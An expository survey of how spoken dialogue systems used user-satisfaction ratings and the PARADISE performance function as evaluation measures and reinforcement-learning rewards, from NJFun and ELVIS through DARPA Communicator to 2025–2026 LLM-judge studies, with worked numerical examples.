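# User satisfaction as the reward in spoken dialogue systems, from PARADISE onward

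## Spoken dialogue systems and the user's two roles in their training

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task with a person by speech. In the 1990s and 2000s most of these systems answered telephones. They read email aloud, gave out train times or helped callers find a restaurant. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) says the technology was traditionally used in call centres, where it could lower costs by reducing the need for human operators.

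From 1997 researchers modelled how satisfied callers said they were. They then trained systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher number, called the reward. In several of these systems the reward was user satisfaction, meaning the rating a user gives after a dialogue or a formula's prediction of that rating. Ratings depend on the person giving them as well as on the service, so a system trained to raise them might serve callers better, or it might change how callers speak, what they expect and how they judge.

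### One telephone exchange

Singh, Litman and colleagues built NJFun at AT&T Labs to tell callers about things to do in New Jersey. Their paper *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2000) includes a short sample call. The system opens with "How may I help you?" and the caller asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning.

First, the speech recogniser turns the sound into words and attaches a confidence score. In this call it turned "winetasting" into "wineries" and added a stray "the in the" after it. Language understanding then extracts what the task needs. NJFun indexed its database by activity, place and time of day, so it needed three values from the sentence: winery, Lambertville and morning. Engineers call the blanks these values fill "slots".

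The next component is the dialogue policy, the rule that chooses the system's action from the state of the conversation. The state is a compact summary of the call so far, such as which slots have values and the recogniser's confidence. Young and colleagues write the policy as a_t = π(s_t), where a_t is the action at turn t, s_t is the state and π is the policy. Here the action was to check the town. Response generation puts the action into words, often by filling a gap in a stored sentence, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud: "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?"

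The caller says yes and the cycle starts again. NJFun confirms the time of day with the caller but not the activity, finds a winery in the database and reads out its name. It then asks the caller to rate the call as good, so-so or bad, and the caller says "good".

*Conversational Interfaces* (Zue and Glass, 2000) adds a record of earlier turns to this chain, so a caller who has asked for flights from Boston to Denver can then ask for only United flights without repeating the cities. The paper also explains that the telephone made the first step hard because the line carries a narrow band of frequencies and adds noise and distortion. As late as 2013, Young and colleagues put the word error rate at 15 to 30 per cent in many real settings, including cars and public spaces. Because of such errors, a policy often acts on a state that is partly false.

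### Initiative and confirmation

Much of the early work on dialogue policies concerns two kinds of choice. One is about initiative, or who directs the conversation. Suppose a caller wants a train from York to Leeds on Friday morning. If the system asks "How may I help you?", the caller has the initiative and can make the whole request in one sentence, but the recogniser must handle almost any wording. If the system asks "Which city are you leaving from?", it has the initiative. The answer is likely to be one word from a known list, but the system must ask several more such questions.

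Mixed initiative lies between the two. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes a version in ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. This version let the caller lead and listed the available commands when the caller said nothing for five seconds. Zue and Glass point out that callers left entirely free may not know what the system can do and may ask for things far outside its abilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, write that even systems built on large language models often still do not switch initiative quite naturally.

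The other choice is whether and how to confirm what the user said. Suppose the recogniser returns "Leeds" with middling confidence. The system can confirm the city explicitly by asking "Did you say Leeds?", or implicitly by asking "What time do you want to leave for Leeds?" It can also carry on without checking, or reject the input by saying that it did not understand. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simple rule with three confidence thresholds. The system rejects below the lowest, confirms explicitly between the lowest and the middle one, confirms implicitly between the middle one and the highest, and does not confirm above the highest.

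Explicit confirmation lets the caller correct an error with a plain "no", but it is slow and awkward. Skipping it is risky because frustrated callers who repeat a misrecognised word tend to say it louder and longer, and recognisers handle such speech worse than ordinary speech. Singh and colleagues remark that some users enjoy frequent confirmation even when it is unnecessary, because it reassures them that the system is recognising what they say.

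### Dialogue as a decision process

At first, designers made these choices by hand, usually in a flow chart. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) describes how a designer had to foresee callers' behavior, then test and revise repeatedly, with no guarantee that the final design was the best available. Teams could compare a few versions on real callers, but NJFun alone allowed 2^42 policies, more than four trillion. Reinforcement learning offered a way to learn more from the same calls, because it scores each action in each state instead of one whole policy at a time.

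In 1997 Levin and Pieraccini proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem, and they developed the idea with Eckert in papers of 1998 and 2000. In the 2000 paper, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, the objective combines whatever matters in a given application. They argue that any dialogue system is formally a sequential decision process, and that with some added assumptions it becomes a Markov decision process. Such a process has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on the rest of the call's history.

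Their test case was air travel information. As Frampton and Lemon describe it, the state recorded which slots had values, how many flights the database had returned and whether the system had presented any. The actions included asking an open question, asking for one slot, querying the database, suggesting that the caller relax a constraint, and ending the call. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of turns, the number of records retrieved, a penalty for presenting too many flights, and task success, and did not include a user rating.

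An invented phone line for train information illustrates the calculation. A call has three possible states: the system has no destination, it has an unchecked destination from the speech recogniser, or the call is over. At the end, the caller gives a rating from 1 to 5, which is the reward.

| State | Action | What callers do | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination unchecked | Read out the trains at once | 80% get the right city and rate the call 5; 20% get the wrong one and rate it 1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |
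| Destination unchecked | Check the city, then read out the trains | 95% get the right city but rate the longer call 4; 5% get the wrong one and rate it 1 | 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 |
| No destination | Ask an open question | 70% name a city the recogniser can use; 30% give up and rate the call 1 | 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.24 |
| No destination | Ask "Which city?" | 90% name a city the recogniser can use; 10% give up and rate the call 1 | 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.88 |

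The calculation works backwards from the end of the call. Once a destination is in hand, the better action is worth 4.2, and that figure then enters the value of the two opening questions. The general rule, in the form that Singh and colleagues use, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, R is the expected immediate reward, and P is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards; NJFun used γ = 1, which means no discounting. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. On the train line, the system following this policy asks "Which city?" and then reads out the trains without checking.

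Under that policy, 72 callers in 100 hear the right trains (0.9 × 0.8). If the callers and the recogniser stay the same but the reward becomes 1 when the caller hears the right trains and 0 otherwise, checking the city becomes the better action, with an expected reward of 0.95 against 0.8. The share of callers who hear the right trains then rises to about 86 in 100, while the average rating falls from 3.88 to about 3.57.

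In a working system, nobody knows the percentages beforehand. Singh and colleagues estimated them by dividing the number of times an action in a given state led to a given next state by the number of times the system took that action in that state. This requires a batch of calls in which the system picks at random among sensible actions, because the percentages for an action can't be estimated if the system never takes it.

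### The user as environment and as source of the reward

In the train example, both the percentages and the ratings come from callers. Whether a call moves from "no destination" to "destination unchecked" depends on what callers say and whether they hang up. In reinforcement learning terms, callers are the environment, the part of the world that responds to the program's actions, and Singh and colleagues explicitly identify the environment with the user population. Callers also act as judges when they rate the call they have just had.

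When a dialogue system is trained on ratings, the same person replies to the system and scores it, giving the score after several minutes of listening to its prompts. This sets dialogue apart from the problems to which people had mostly applied reinforcement learning before, which Singh and colleagues list as control, operations research and game-playing. In a board game, for example, the rules fix the score, and the opponent's opinion of the game doesn't affect it.

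The reward can be something other than a user's rating. NJFun's designers collected ratings but chose to optimise task completion. Walker considered using satisfaction, task completion or user effort as the reward and found each inadequate alone. For instance, requiring callers to confirm every utterance lowers satisfaction without necessarily raising completion, while satisfaction by itself does not measure whether the caller completed the task. Walker's solution was PARADISE, which predicts satisfaction from task success and measured burdens such as call length.

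Because the speech recogniser may be wrong, later systems often used partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which keep a probability for every possible state. They also often trained on user simulators, which are programs that play the caller. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) still describes a conversation as an agent acting on an environment that responds, with a reward for quality at the end.

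### Satisfaction as a function of service and user

Write S for satisfaction, q for the service the user received (whether the trains were right, how long the call took) and u for the state of the user, which covers vocabulary, expectations, skill with the system and standards. Then

S = g(q, u).

Möller, in *A New Taxonomy for the Quality of Telephone Services* (2002), expresses the same idea in words, describing quality as a compromise between what users expect or desire and what they perceive while using the service. Two callers can thus have identical calls and rate them differently. Möller's diagram of the influences on quality includes the user's attitude, emotions, experience, goals and knowledge of the task, but the paper does not analyze them. The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2003), lists "user factors" under a separate heading from system, task, environment and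 context factors in its recommendation on evaluating such services. The user's state also enters the questionnaires directly. Two of the nine items that Walker summed into a satisfaction score are labeled "User Expertise" and "Expected Behavior".

A policy can raise S through q alone, without changing how callers speak or judge. On the train line, it might ask callers to confirm the city only when the recogniser's confidence is low, so that most callers hear their train information right away and the system still catches many of the errors.

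It can also raise S through u alone. Suppose the system opens with a warning that the service is experimental and often makes mistakes, and callers who get the wrong trains then rate the call 2 instead of 1. The value of reading out the trains at once rises from 4.2 to 4.4 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2), although just as many callers hear the wrong trains. The warning may be accurate, and callers are arguably better off knowing the system's limits, but the higher rating is not evidence of a better service.

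The third route changes both the user and the service, and here changing the user does the user some good. Walker explains that the case for directive prompts is that they guide callers towards things the system is more likely to understand. When a caller learns to answer with just a city name, the service improves too, because the recogniser makes fewer errors. If the share of right cities rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the value of reading out the trains at once rises from 4.2 to 4.6 by the caller's old standards. But Walker adds that giving one item at a time can be tedious for the caller. Zue and Glass report that some designers thought it practical to ask users to speak in a more structured way, while others held that people are more comfortable with an interface that behaves somewhat like a human agent.

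Vocabulary and skill thus work mostly by way of q, whereas expectations and standards act on the rating directly. When service and user both change, from q₀ and u₀ to q₁ and u₁, the rise in satisfaction splits into two parts:

S₁ − S₀ = [g(q₁, u₀) − g(q₀, u₀)] + [g(q₁, u₁) − g(q₁, u₀)].

The first bracket is the change in service as the user would have judged it at the outset. The second is the change in judgement with the service held fixed. Combining the warning with the directive prompt raises the value from 4.2 to 4.7, with 0.4 of the rise in the first bracket and 0.1 in the second. This split depends on which standards are used to judge the change in service. By the callers' new, lower expectations, the better service accounts for only 0.3 of the rise.

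A learner that receives only S cannot make this division, and its state helps little. The reduced state that Walker used for learning in ELVIS had four variables: whether the system had the caller's name, which initiative style it was using, how far the task had progressed, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarise messages. None represented the caller's expectations. When a formula replaces the caller's own rating, a change in u can raise the reward only by changing one of the formula's inputs.

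## How PARADISE predicts satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs

The formula Walker used for ELVIS came from a problem in evaluation. In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two programs that gave Italian train times. Agent A confirmed the cities explicitly, and Agent B did so implicitly while asking about the departure time. Agent A completed more transactions with fewer repairs, but its dialogues ran about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether A's success or B's speed counted for more.

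*PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation; Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed settling such questions with users' ratings. If users rate enough dialogues that differ in success and length, a regression can estimate how much each contributes to the rating. The weights put success and speed on one scale. The method assumes that a dialogue system's overall goal is usability and that satisfaction ratings are a fair indicator of it.

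*Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, listed more than a dozen measures available to evaluators, from the number of turns to the share of correct answers. Many of these overlapped, and nobody knew how to trade one off against another. Scoring against reference answers also required one correct reply to every user utterance, so evaluators could not use the same answers for a system that replies with a summary and one that asks a clarifying question.

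### Measuring task success

PARADISE first describes the task independently of how any system carries it out. It uses an attribute-value matrix, which lists the pieces of information the caller and system must exchange and the possible values of each. The simplified train task in the paper has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. The caller supplies the first three and the system supplies the departure time.

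Each test caller receives a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, with an answer key (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 pm). In the paper's sample dialogues, Agent A completes the task in 23 utterances and Agent B in 10. Both dialogues end with the same four values, so PARADISE counts them as equally successful.

The evaluator tallies the values from many dialogues in a confusion matrix. The columns represent the values in the key, and the rows represent the values that the caller and system actually exchanged, so correct values fall on the diagonal. If the caller corrects a misunderstanding during the call, the matrix records only the correct final value, and PARADISE counts the misunderstanding later as a cost.

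The kappa coefficient turns the matrix into a single score:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when the matches are no more frequent than chance would produce. Walker and colleagues estimate chance agreement from the key itself:

P(E) = Σ (tᵢ / T)²

Here tᵢ is the total of column i and T is the total of the whole matrix.

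All the data in the paper's worked example are invented. Walker and colleagues made them up to illustrate the method, basing the confusion matrices roughly on Danieli and Gerbino's results. A hundred dialogues with four attributes each give 400 values. For Agent A, 318 of these match the key, so P(A) = 0.795. The column totals give P(E) = 0.079, and

κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777.

For Agent B, 236 values match, so P(A) is 0.59 and kappa is 0.555.

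Kappa corrects for chance agreement so that evaluators can compare systems with different tasks. A system that only has to tell morning from evening gets half its values right by guessing. Walker and colleagues concede in a footnote that pooling all the attributes in one matrix weakens the correction, because chance agreement is then spread over 14 values instead of two or four. Agent A's kappa is about 0.70 for each attribute when computed separately.

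### Costs, ratings and weights

A dialogue cost is anything in the conversation that a designer would want to reduce. Efficiency costs include the number of utterances and the elapsed time. Qualitative costs include repairs, inappropriate replies and slow responses. Agent A's sample dialogue contains ten repair utterances. Agent B's contains one, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening", which counts as half a repair because it also answers the question about time.

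Seconds, utterances and kappa have different units, so the method converts each into a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

The performance function is then

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs and α and the wᵢ are weights. To find the weights, the evaluator asks users after each dialogue how far they agree with one or more statements about the system, and combines the answers into a satisfaction score. Multiple linear regression then picks the weights that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Because every predictor is a z-score, a larger weight means a larger contribution to satisfaction.

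The invented experiment has 16 users, eight for each agent, with ratings from 1 to 6. A regression on kappa, utterances and repairs finds that the number of utterances is not a significant predictor, partly because it carries nearly the same information as the number of repairs (the correlation is 0.91). A second regression without it gives

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs).

This function accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in the ratings, where 100 per cent would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than guessing the average rating for everyone.

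Users 5 and 11 in the invented data had the two sample dialogues. Across all 16 users, kappa averages 0.747 with a standard deviation of 0.348, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3.

| | User 5, Agent A | User 11, Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs | 10 | 0.5 |
| N(κ) | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| N(repairs) | −0.694 | −1.466 |
| Performance | 0.40 × 0.727 + 0.78 × 0.694 = 0.83 | 0.40 × 0.727 + 0.78 × 1.466 = 1.43 |
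| Predicted rating | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Invented rating | 4 | 6 |

The predicted ratings are performance scores converted back to the rating scale, using the ratings' mean of 2.75 and standard deviation of 1.84 in these data. Both users got the right train, so their predicted ratings differ only because of repairs.

Agent A's average performance is −0.44 and Agent B's is 0.44, although the difference is only a trend (p < 0.07). Agent B, the faster agent, scores higher despite its lower kappa. The data are invented, so this result doesn't show which of the real agents is better. Agent A's dialogues average 27 repairs in the invented sample and Agent B's about 10, whereas Danieli and Gerbino had found fewer repairs with Agent A.

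### Prediction without ratings

Once the weights are known, Walker and colleagues write, "user satisfaction ratings no longer need to be collected", because task success and costs are enough to predict them. As an example, they apply the function to the parts of dialogues that repair a wrong departure city. Agent B's strategy scores 0.45 and Agent A's −0.28, so a system that has both should use B's. This assumes that weights fitted to whole dialogues also hold for parts of them, which Walker and colleagues say researchers should test. Because the function needs no new ratings, it could also serve as a reward, as it did in ELVIS.

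The same paper cautions against assuming that a performance function will generalize to other systems or tasks, and recommends refitting it on many of them to see which factors recur. It also notes that kappa does not measure the quality of a correct answer. A system that suggests a slow local train scores as well as one that suggests an express.

Of the two variables in S = g(q, u), the performance function's inputs measure only q, the service. The weights reflect what the experiment's participants expected and how strictly they judged at the time. If later users judge differently, the predictions will be inaccurate, and an evaluator who has stopped collecting ratings will not find out.

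### Fits on real systems

In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) fitted performance functions to dialogues with three working systems. They trained models on some dialogues and tested them on others, across systems, experimental conditions and user populations. They concluded that the models generalised well and were a first approximation to a general model of usability. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) had reported the same for two systems earlier that year.

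The model for ELVIS, the email system, accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, according to a quotation from the paper on a page of seminar questions by Bruninghaus, Soller, Bell and fellow students. One student objected that similar accuracy across systems might only mean that the models predicted satisfaction equally poorly for all of them.

A larger test used systems from DARPA Communicator, a programme through which the US defence research agency funded telephone systems for planning trips. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001) analysed 662 dialogues with nine systems from June 2000. Satisfaction was the sum of five survey items: how well the synthetic voice worked, how easy the task was, whether callers knew what they could say, whether the system behaved as expected, and whether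 they would use it again. Four measures together accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Completing the assigned trip had the largest weight (0.45), followed by word accuracy (0.17), the length of the call (−0.15) and the average length of the system's turns (0.12).

The team then labelled each system utterance by its function, such as asking for a date, quoting a price or apologising, and adding counts of these raised the fit to 42 per cent. Many of the useful counts seem to show how far the caller got. For example, a system asks whether the trip is a return only after it has understood the outward leg. A caller who gets halfway through a booking is plausibly less annoyed than one whose destination the system never understands, and a three-level completion score doesn't capture that difference.

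The positive weight on longer system turns was puzzling because long prompts should lower satisfaction. Walker and colleagues suspected that the long turns were the ones that presented flights, so turn length merely showed which callers had reached that stage. To test this, they removed turn length from the model, but the amount of flight information did not take its place as a predictor, and the fit got worse. They wrote that the reason for the positive weight remained unclear.

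The evaluation ran again in 2001, with eight systems and 1,242 dialogues. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, fitted a model to each year:

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of system turns | 0.14 (duration) | 0.41 (words) |
| Speech recognition | 0.21 (sentence accuracy) | −0.17 (sentence error) |
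| Overlaps between system and user | not in model | −0.15 |
| User words per turn | not in model | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

The same four factors are the strongest predictors in both years, which supports the idea that some predictors recur, but their weights differ. Task duration had about three times as much weight in 2001 as in 2000. Walker and colleagues suggest this may be because more callers were completing their tasks. They attribute the weaker fit in 2001 to greater variety. The 2001 tasks ranged from simple round trips to trips with several legs, a hotel and a car. The study also had two groups of callers, and each caller used one system over six months instead of trying all nine in a few days.

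The measure of task success had also changed. In 2000 annotators judged by hand whether the caller had completed the assigned trip, but in 2001 the team derived completion partly from callers' answers to the same post-call survey that supplied the satisfaction score. A link between completion and satisfaction in 2001 is therefore weaker evidence that task success makes callers satisfied.

*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to conversations between librarians and patrons. Task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. The number of overlapping turns in talk outside the task was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflected rapport. In the 2001 Communicator model, by contrast, overlap lowered predicted satisfaction.

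### Objections to the regression

Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, tested the method on a Slovenian weather service that was still under development. They ran two experiments, with 76 and 68 users, in which a hidden human did the speech understanding. This removed recognition errors, usually the dominant predictor of satisfaction, so they could see what else affected it. The human also managed the dialogue in the first experiment, but a program managed it in the second.

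Several of their objections concern the statistics. Linear regression requires that each predictor be roughly linearly related to satisfaction and that the predictors not correlate strongly with one another. When two predictors correlate above about 0.7, small changes in the data can shift the weights greatly. They advise dropping the less significant of the two. Some of the high correlations they found were not obvious beforehand, such as the one between missing responses and help messages.

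In their 1997 paper, Walker and colleagues call the additive formula an assumption and allow that future data might require interaction terms, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Later work suggests that such terms matter. Engelbrecht, Kühnel and Möller found in 2008 that users base their judgement on different aspects of a system depending on the number of speech understanding errors. A single weight for call length, for example, then averages over situations in which length matters a lot and situations in which it hardly matters.

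Hajdinjak and Mihelič point out that the ratings need converting to z-scores as well as the predictors, which earlier papers had not mentioned. They recommend converting predictions back to the original scale afterwards, because the relative error is then usually much smaller. The gain is mostly in presentation. If the average rating is 2.75 and a user gives 3, the same prediction error is twelve times larger as a proportion of the z-score than as a proportion of the rating, but its size in points on the original scale is unchanged.

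Hone and Graham criticized the survey itself in 2000, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič take up their argument. Hone and Graham wrote that the survey's items were based on neither theory nor well-conducted empirical research, and that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the items measure the same thing. The eight-item version used in the Slovenian experiments includes questions about whether the voice was easy to understand, whether the pace was right and whether the user knew what to say at each point. It's not obvious that these answers should be added together, since a caller can know what to say to a system whose voice is hard to understand.

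When Hajdinjak and Mihelič modelled the satisfaction items one by one, the dialogue measures barely predicted some of them. In the second experiment, their regressions explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in "User Expertise", the item about knowing what to say. They suggest summing only the items relevant to the component under study.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič's results also depended on how they treated outliers and which dialogue manager they tested. Their models explained 58 per cent of the variance in the full satisfaction score in the first experiment and 26 per cent in the second after they removed about 10 per cent of the observations as outliers, but only 44 and 18 per cent with those observations included. The two performance functions had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, the largest weight (−0.69) went to replies saying that the requested forecast was not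 available. In the second, the new dialogue manager was better at steering users towards forecasts that did exist. Such replies no longer predicted satisfaction, and the share of turns spent checking information became an important predictor. Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute this change to a real difference between the two ways of managing the dialogue. That may be right, but it also means that one improvement to one system made its performance function out of date.

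Another doubt is whether the models can predict the ratings of new users. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, fitted models to ratings of a system for controlling household devices (28 users) and a restaurant guide called BoRIS (40 users). The models explained 58 and 47 per cent of the variance in the ratings they were trained on, but only 20 and 24 per cent when each user's ratings were predicted from a model trained on the other users. Part of the drop is probably due to overfitting, since there were many candidate predictors and few users, and part may come from real differences in how people judge.

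Engelbrecht and Möller nevertheless defend the method. They argue that single ratings contain a lot of measurement error, and that evaluators care about averages over groups of dialogues, which the models predict much better than single ratings. For the household system, predicted and real averages both led to the conclusion that word accuracy should not fall below 73 per cent. For BoRIS, the models reproduced the sharp drop in ratings when a synthetic voice replaced a recorded one.

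An evaluator choosing between two versions of a system needs average ratings, but even the predicted averages were partly wrong. The models did not predict the differences between the recorded speakers. They also predicted a nearly significant gap between explicit and implicit confirmation (p = 0.08 to 0.09), although users' actual ratings showed practically none (p = 0.89). With a larger sample of predicted ratings, an evaluator could easily have concluded that users preferred one type of confirmation.

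Predicting satisfaction with other systems was harder still. Studies by Möller's group had found that accuracy dropped drastically on data from a new system, contrary to what Walker, Kamm and Litman reported. In *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010) tried to fix this by replacing linear regression with a combination of probabilistic classifiers, each trained on a different set of dialogues. The predictions of one classifier, trained only on 45 calls to commercial public transport lines, had a correlation of −0.24 with the ratings in the pooled test data. The best combinations reached 0.47, or about 22 per cent of the variance, which Engelbrecht and colleagues judged too low for practical use.

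### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

In several recent evaluations, large language models rate satisfaction instead of users. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score satisfaction with a coding assistant's replies from 1 to 5, and manual reviews agreed with the scores in over 87 per cent of cases. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) sorts dialogues into satisfied, dissatisfied and neutral, with logistic regression as one component. In its datasets, "satisfied" means that the system resolved the user's queries and achieved their goals. This definition makes task success part of satisfaction, whereas PARADISE estimates how strongly the two are related.

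*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) instead measures satisfaction separately from task success and dialogue length, the two main ingredients of PARADISE's performance function. Simulated users talk to the system, and a program checks task success from the final booking. A language model then judges which of two dialogues would have satisfied the user more, under instructions to ignore task success and not to favour shorter dialogues. This separation keeps the measures from influencing each other, but the satisfaction judgement is, according to the paper, an observer's guess at how a user would have felt.

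Other papers have returned to collecting judgments from people. *AURA* (2025) examines the trade-off between Agents A and B with one side held equal. Participants compared conversations that two agents had held with a simulated user. Both agents completed 26 per cent of the airline tasks, and participants tended to prefer the one that scored higher on the paper's own measure of how an agent behaves during a task. For shopping tasks, the two agents scored equally on that measure, and task completion strongly predicted which one participants preferred. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) collects feedback on single replies from the original users, because a rating of the whole conversation, as in PARADISE, can't show which reply caused a problem.

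The regression approach is also still used. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) extends it from satisfaction to sales by testing which dimensions of an LLM judge's quality score predict whether a customer buys. It finds that high-quality dialogues do not necessarily lead to a purchase.

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applies PARADISE almost as Walker and colleagues described it. Programmers used GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant to check whether the code of a health records system met requirements drawn from US privacy law. Their average ratings of the answers were between 3.27 and 3.34 out of 4. Measured against experts' answers on a scale where 1 is perfect, the assistant scored 0.38 for judging whether the code met a requirement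 and 0.20 for finding the relevant code. In one case it cited the code for resetting a password as evidence about creating passwords, and the participant strongly agreed.

From 21 candidate predictors and 32 dialogues, the regression kept three:

Satisfaction = −0.583 N(words per response) − 0.485 N(given data) + 0.422 N(proactive interaction)

"Given data" counts the turns in which the assistant supplied information. Task success was the last predictor to drop out of the regression (p = 0.134). Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction and warn against using this function to optimise an assistant. But with only 32 dialogues, the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect of task success.

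The other weights also need careful interpretation. The researchers took the negative weight on given data as a sign that users disliked information-dumping, but that count correlated at 0.98 with the number of turns, which they had removed as redundant. The weight may therefore mean that users disliked long conversations. Longer system turns went with higher satisfaction in both Communicator models but with lower satisfaction here, where users read the answers on a screen instead of hearing them over the telephone.

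## Training on predicted satisfaction: ELVIS and the systems that followed

In *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (1998), Walker, Fromer and Narayanan used a performance function as the reward in ELVIS (EmaiL Voice Interactive System), AT&T's telephone email reader. They varied the system's behaviour from call to call and fitted the function to the callers' ratings. They then used it to score every call and calculated which choices tended to lead to high scores. Walker repeated the procedure in 2000 and tested the learned policy on new callers.

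### The choices in ELVIS

ELVIS could find messages by sender or subject, summarise a folder and read messages aloud. Callers could interrupt it while it was speaking ("barge-in"). Walker fixed most of its behaviour in advance, including help messages and rejections, and offered alternatives only where the best choice was not obvious.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Who leads the call | The system throughout, or mixed initiative |
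| How to summarise a folder | By sender and subject; by whichever of the two suits the context; or ask the caller which to use |
| What to do when several messages match a request | List them and start reading the first; only list them; or list them and tell the caller what to say to hear each one |

ELVIS tracked 13 variables to run a call, which allow 110,592 combinations. A learner needs many examples of each state, so Walker reduced the learner's state to the four variables described earlier, which give 18 states. One state comes before the caller has given a name, and another comes just after, when ELVIS picks an initiative style. Each of the two styles then has eight states, and in six of them ELVIS chooses among three ways of reading or summarising. That makes 2 × 3¹² = 1,062,882 possible policies.

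For training, 73 people each called ELVIS three times, for a total of 219 dialogues. Each call involved two small tasks, such as finding out when and where Kim's meeting was. ELVIS picked among the options at random, then kept to its choice for the rest of the call to avoid confusing the caller.

### From nine questions to a reward

After each call, users filled in a web form about ELVIS. They reported whether it was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether the message was easy to find, whether the pace was right, and whether they knew what they could say. They also reported how often ELVIS was slow to reply, whether it worked as they expected, how it compared with touch-tone voice mail, and whether they would use it regularly. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added up the numbers. The paper gives the possible range of the total as 8 to 40, which would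 fit eight questions rather than nine.

The regression on these totals kept four predictors:

Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%

Comp is perceived task success, 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 otherwise. Walker preferred it to the answer key because it had predicted satisfaction better in earlier work. MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's meaning the system recognized. If the caller says "Read my messages from Kim" and the system recognizes only "read", it gets one concept of two and scores 0.5. The last two terms are the numbers of interruptions and rejections divided by the number of utterances in the call. All four terms are z-scores. The weight on rejections is positive, even though rejections burden the caller.

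The function explained 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Walker also fitted it repeatedly to nine-tenths of the calls and tested it on the remaining tenth, where it explained 38 per cent on average. This is good evidence against overfitting to particular calls. But each person had made three calls and Walker divided the calls at random, so most people probably had calls in both parts. The check is therefore little evidence of how well the function predicts new people's ratings. Engelbrecht and Möller later saw the fit of such models drop by half or more when tested on new people.

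ELVIS had two other reward formulas, one in the 1998 paper and the other in Fromer's (1998) master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System*.

| | Walker and colleagues, 1998 | Fromer, 1998 | Walker, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Perceived task success | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Elapsed time | −0.15 | −0.34 | not in model |
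| System turns | not in model | 0.26 | not in model |
| Rejections | not in model | 0.20 | 0.15 (share) |
| Interruptions | not in model | −0.10 | −0.09 (share) |
| Variance explained | 38% | 37% | 39% |

Recognition has the largest weight in all three formulas, and they fit about equally well. They differ most in how they treat the length of a call. The first formula deducts points for a longer call. Fromer's deducts points for time but adds some for extra system turns, a combination that Fromer calls "nonintuitive". In the last, length itself carries no penalty. The choice of formula might not matter to an evaluator comparing average scores, but a learner would be optimizing something different with each.

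### How the final reward reaches earlier choices

ELVIS received its reward only at the end of a call, and every earlier step earned 0. To find the value of an earlier choice, Walker used the recursive rule given above for Q(s, a), without discounting. In the train example, one pass backwards from the end was enough, but email callers can return to an earlier state, so the value of that state depends partly on itself. Value iteration therefore starts from guessed values, applies the rule to every state, and repeats with the new values until they barely change.

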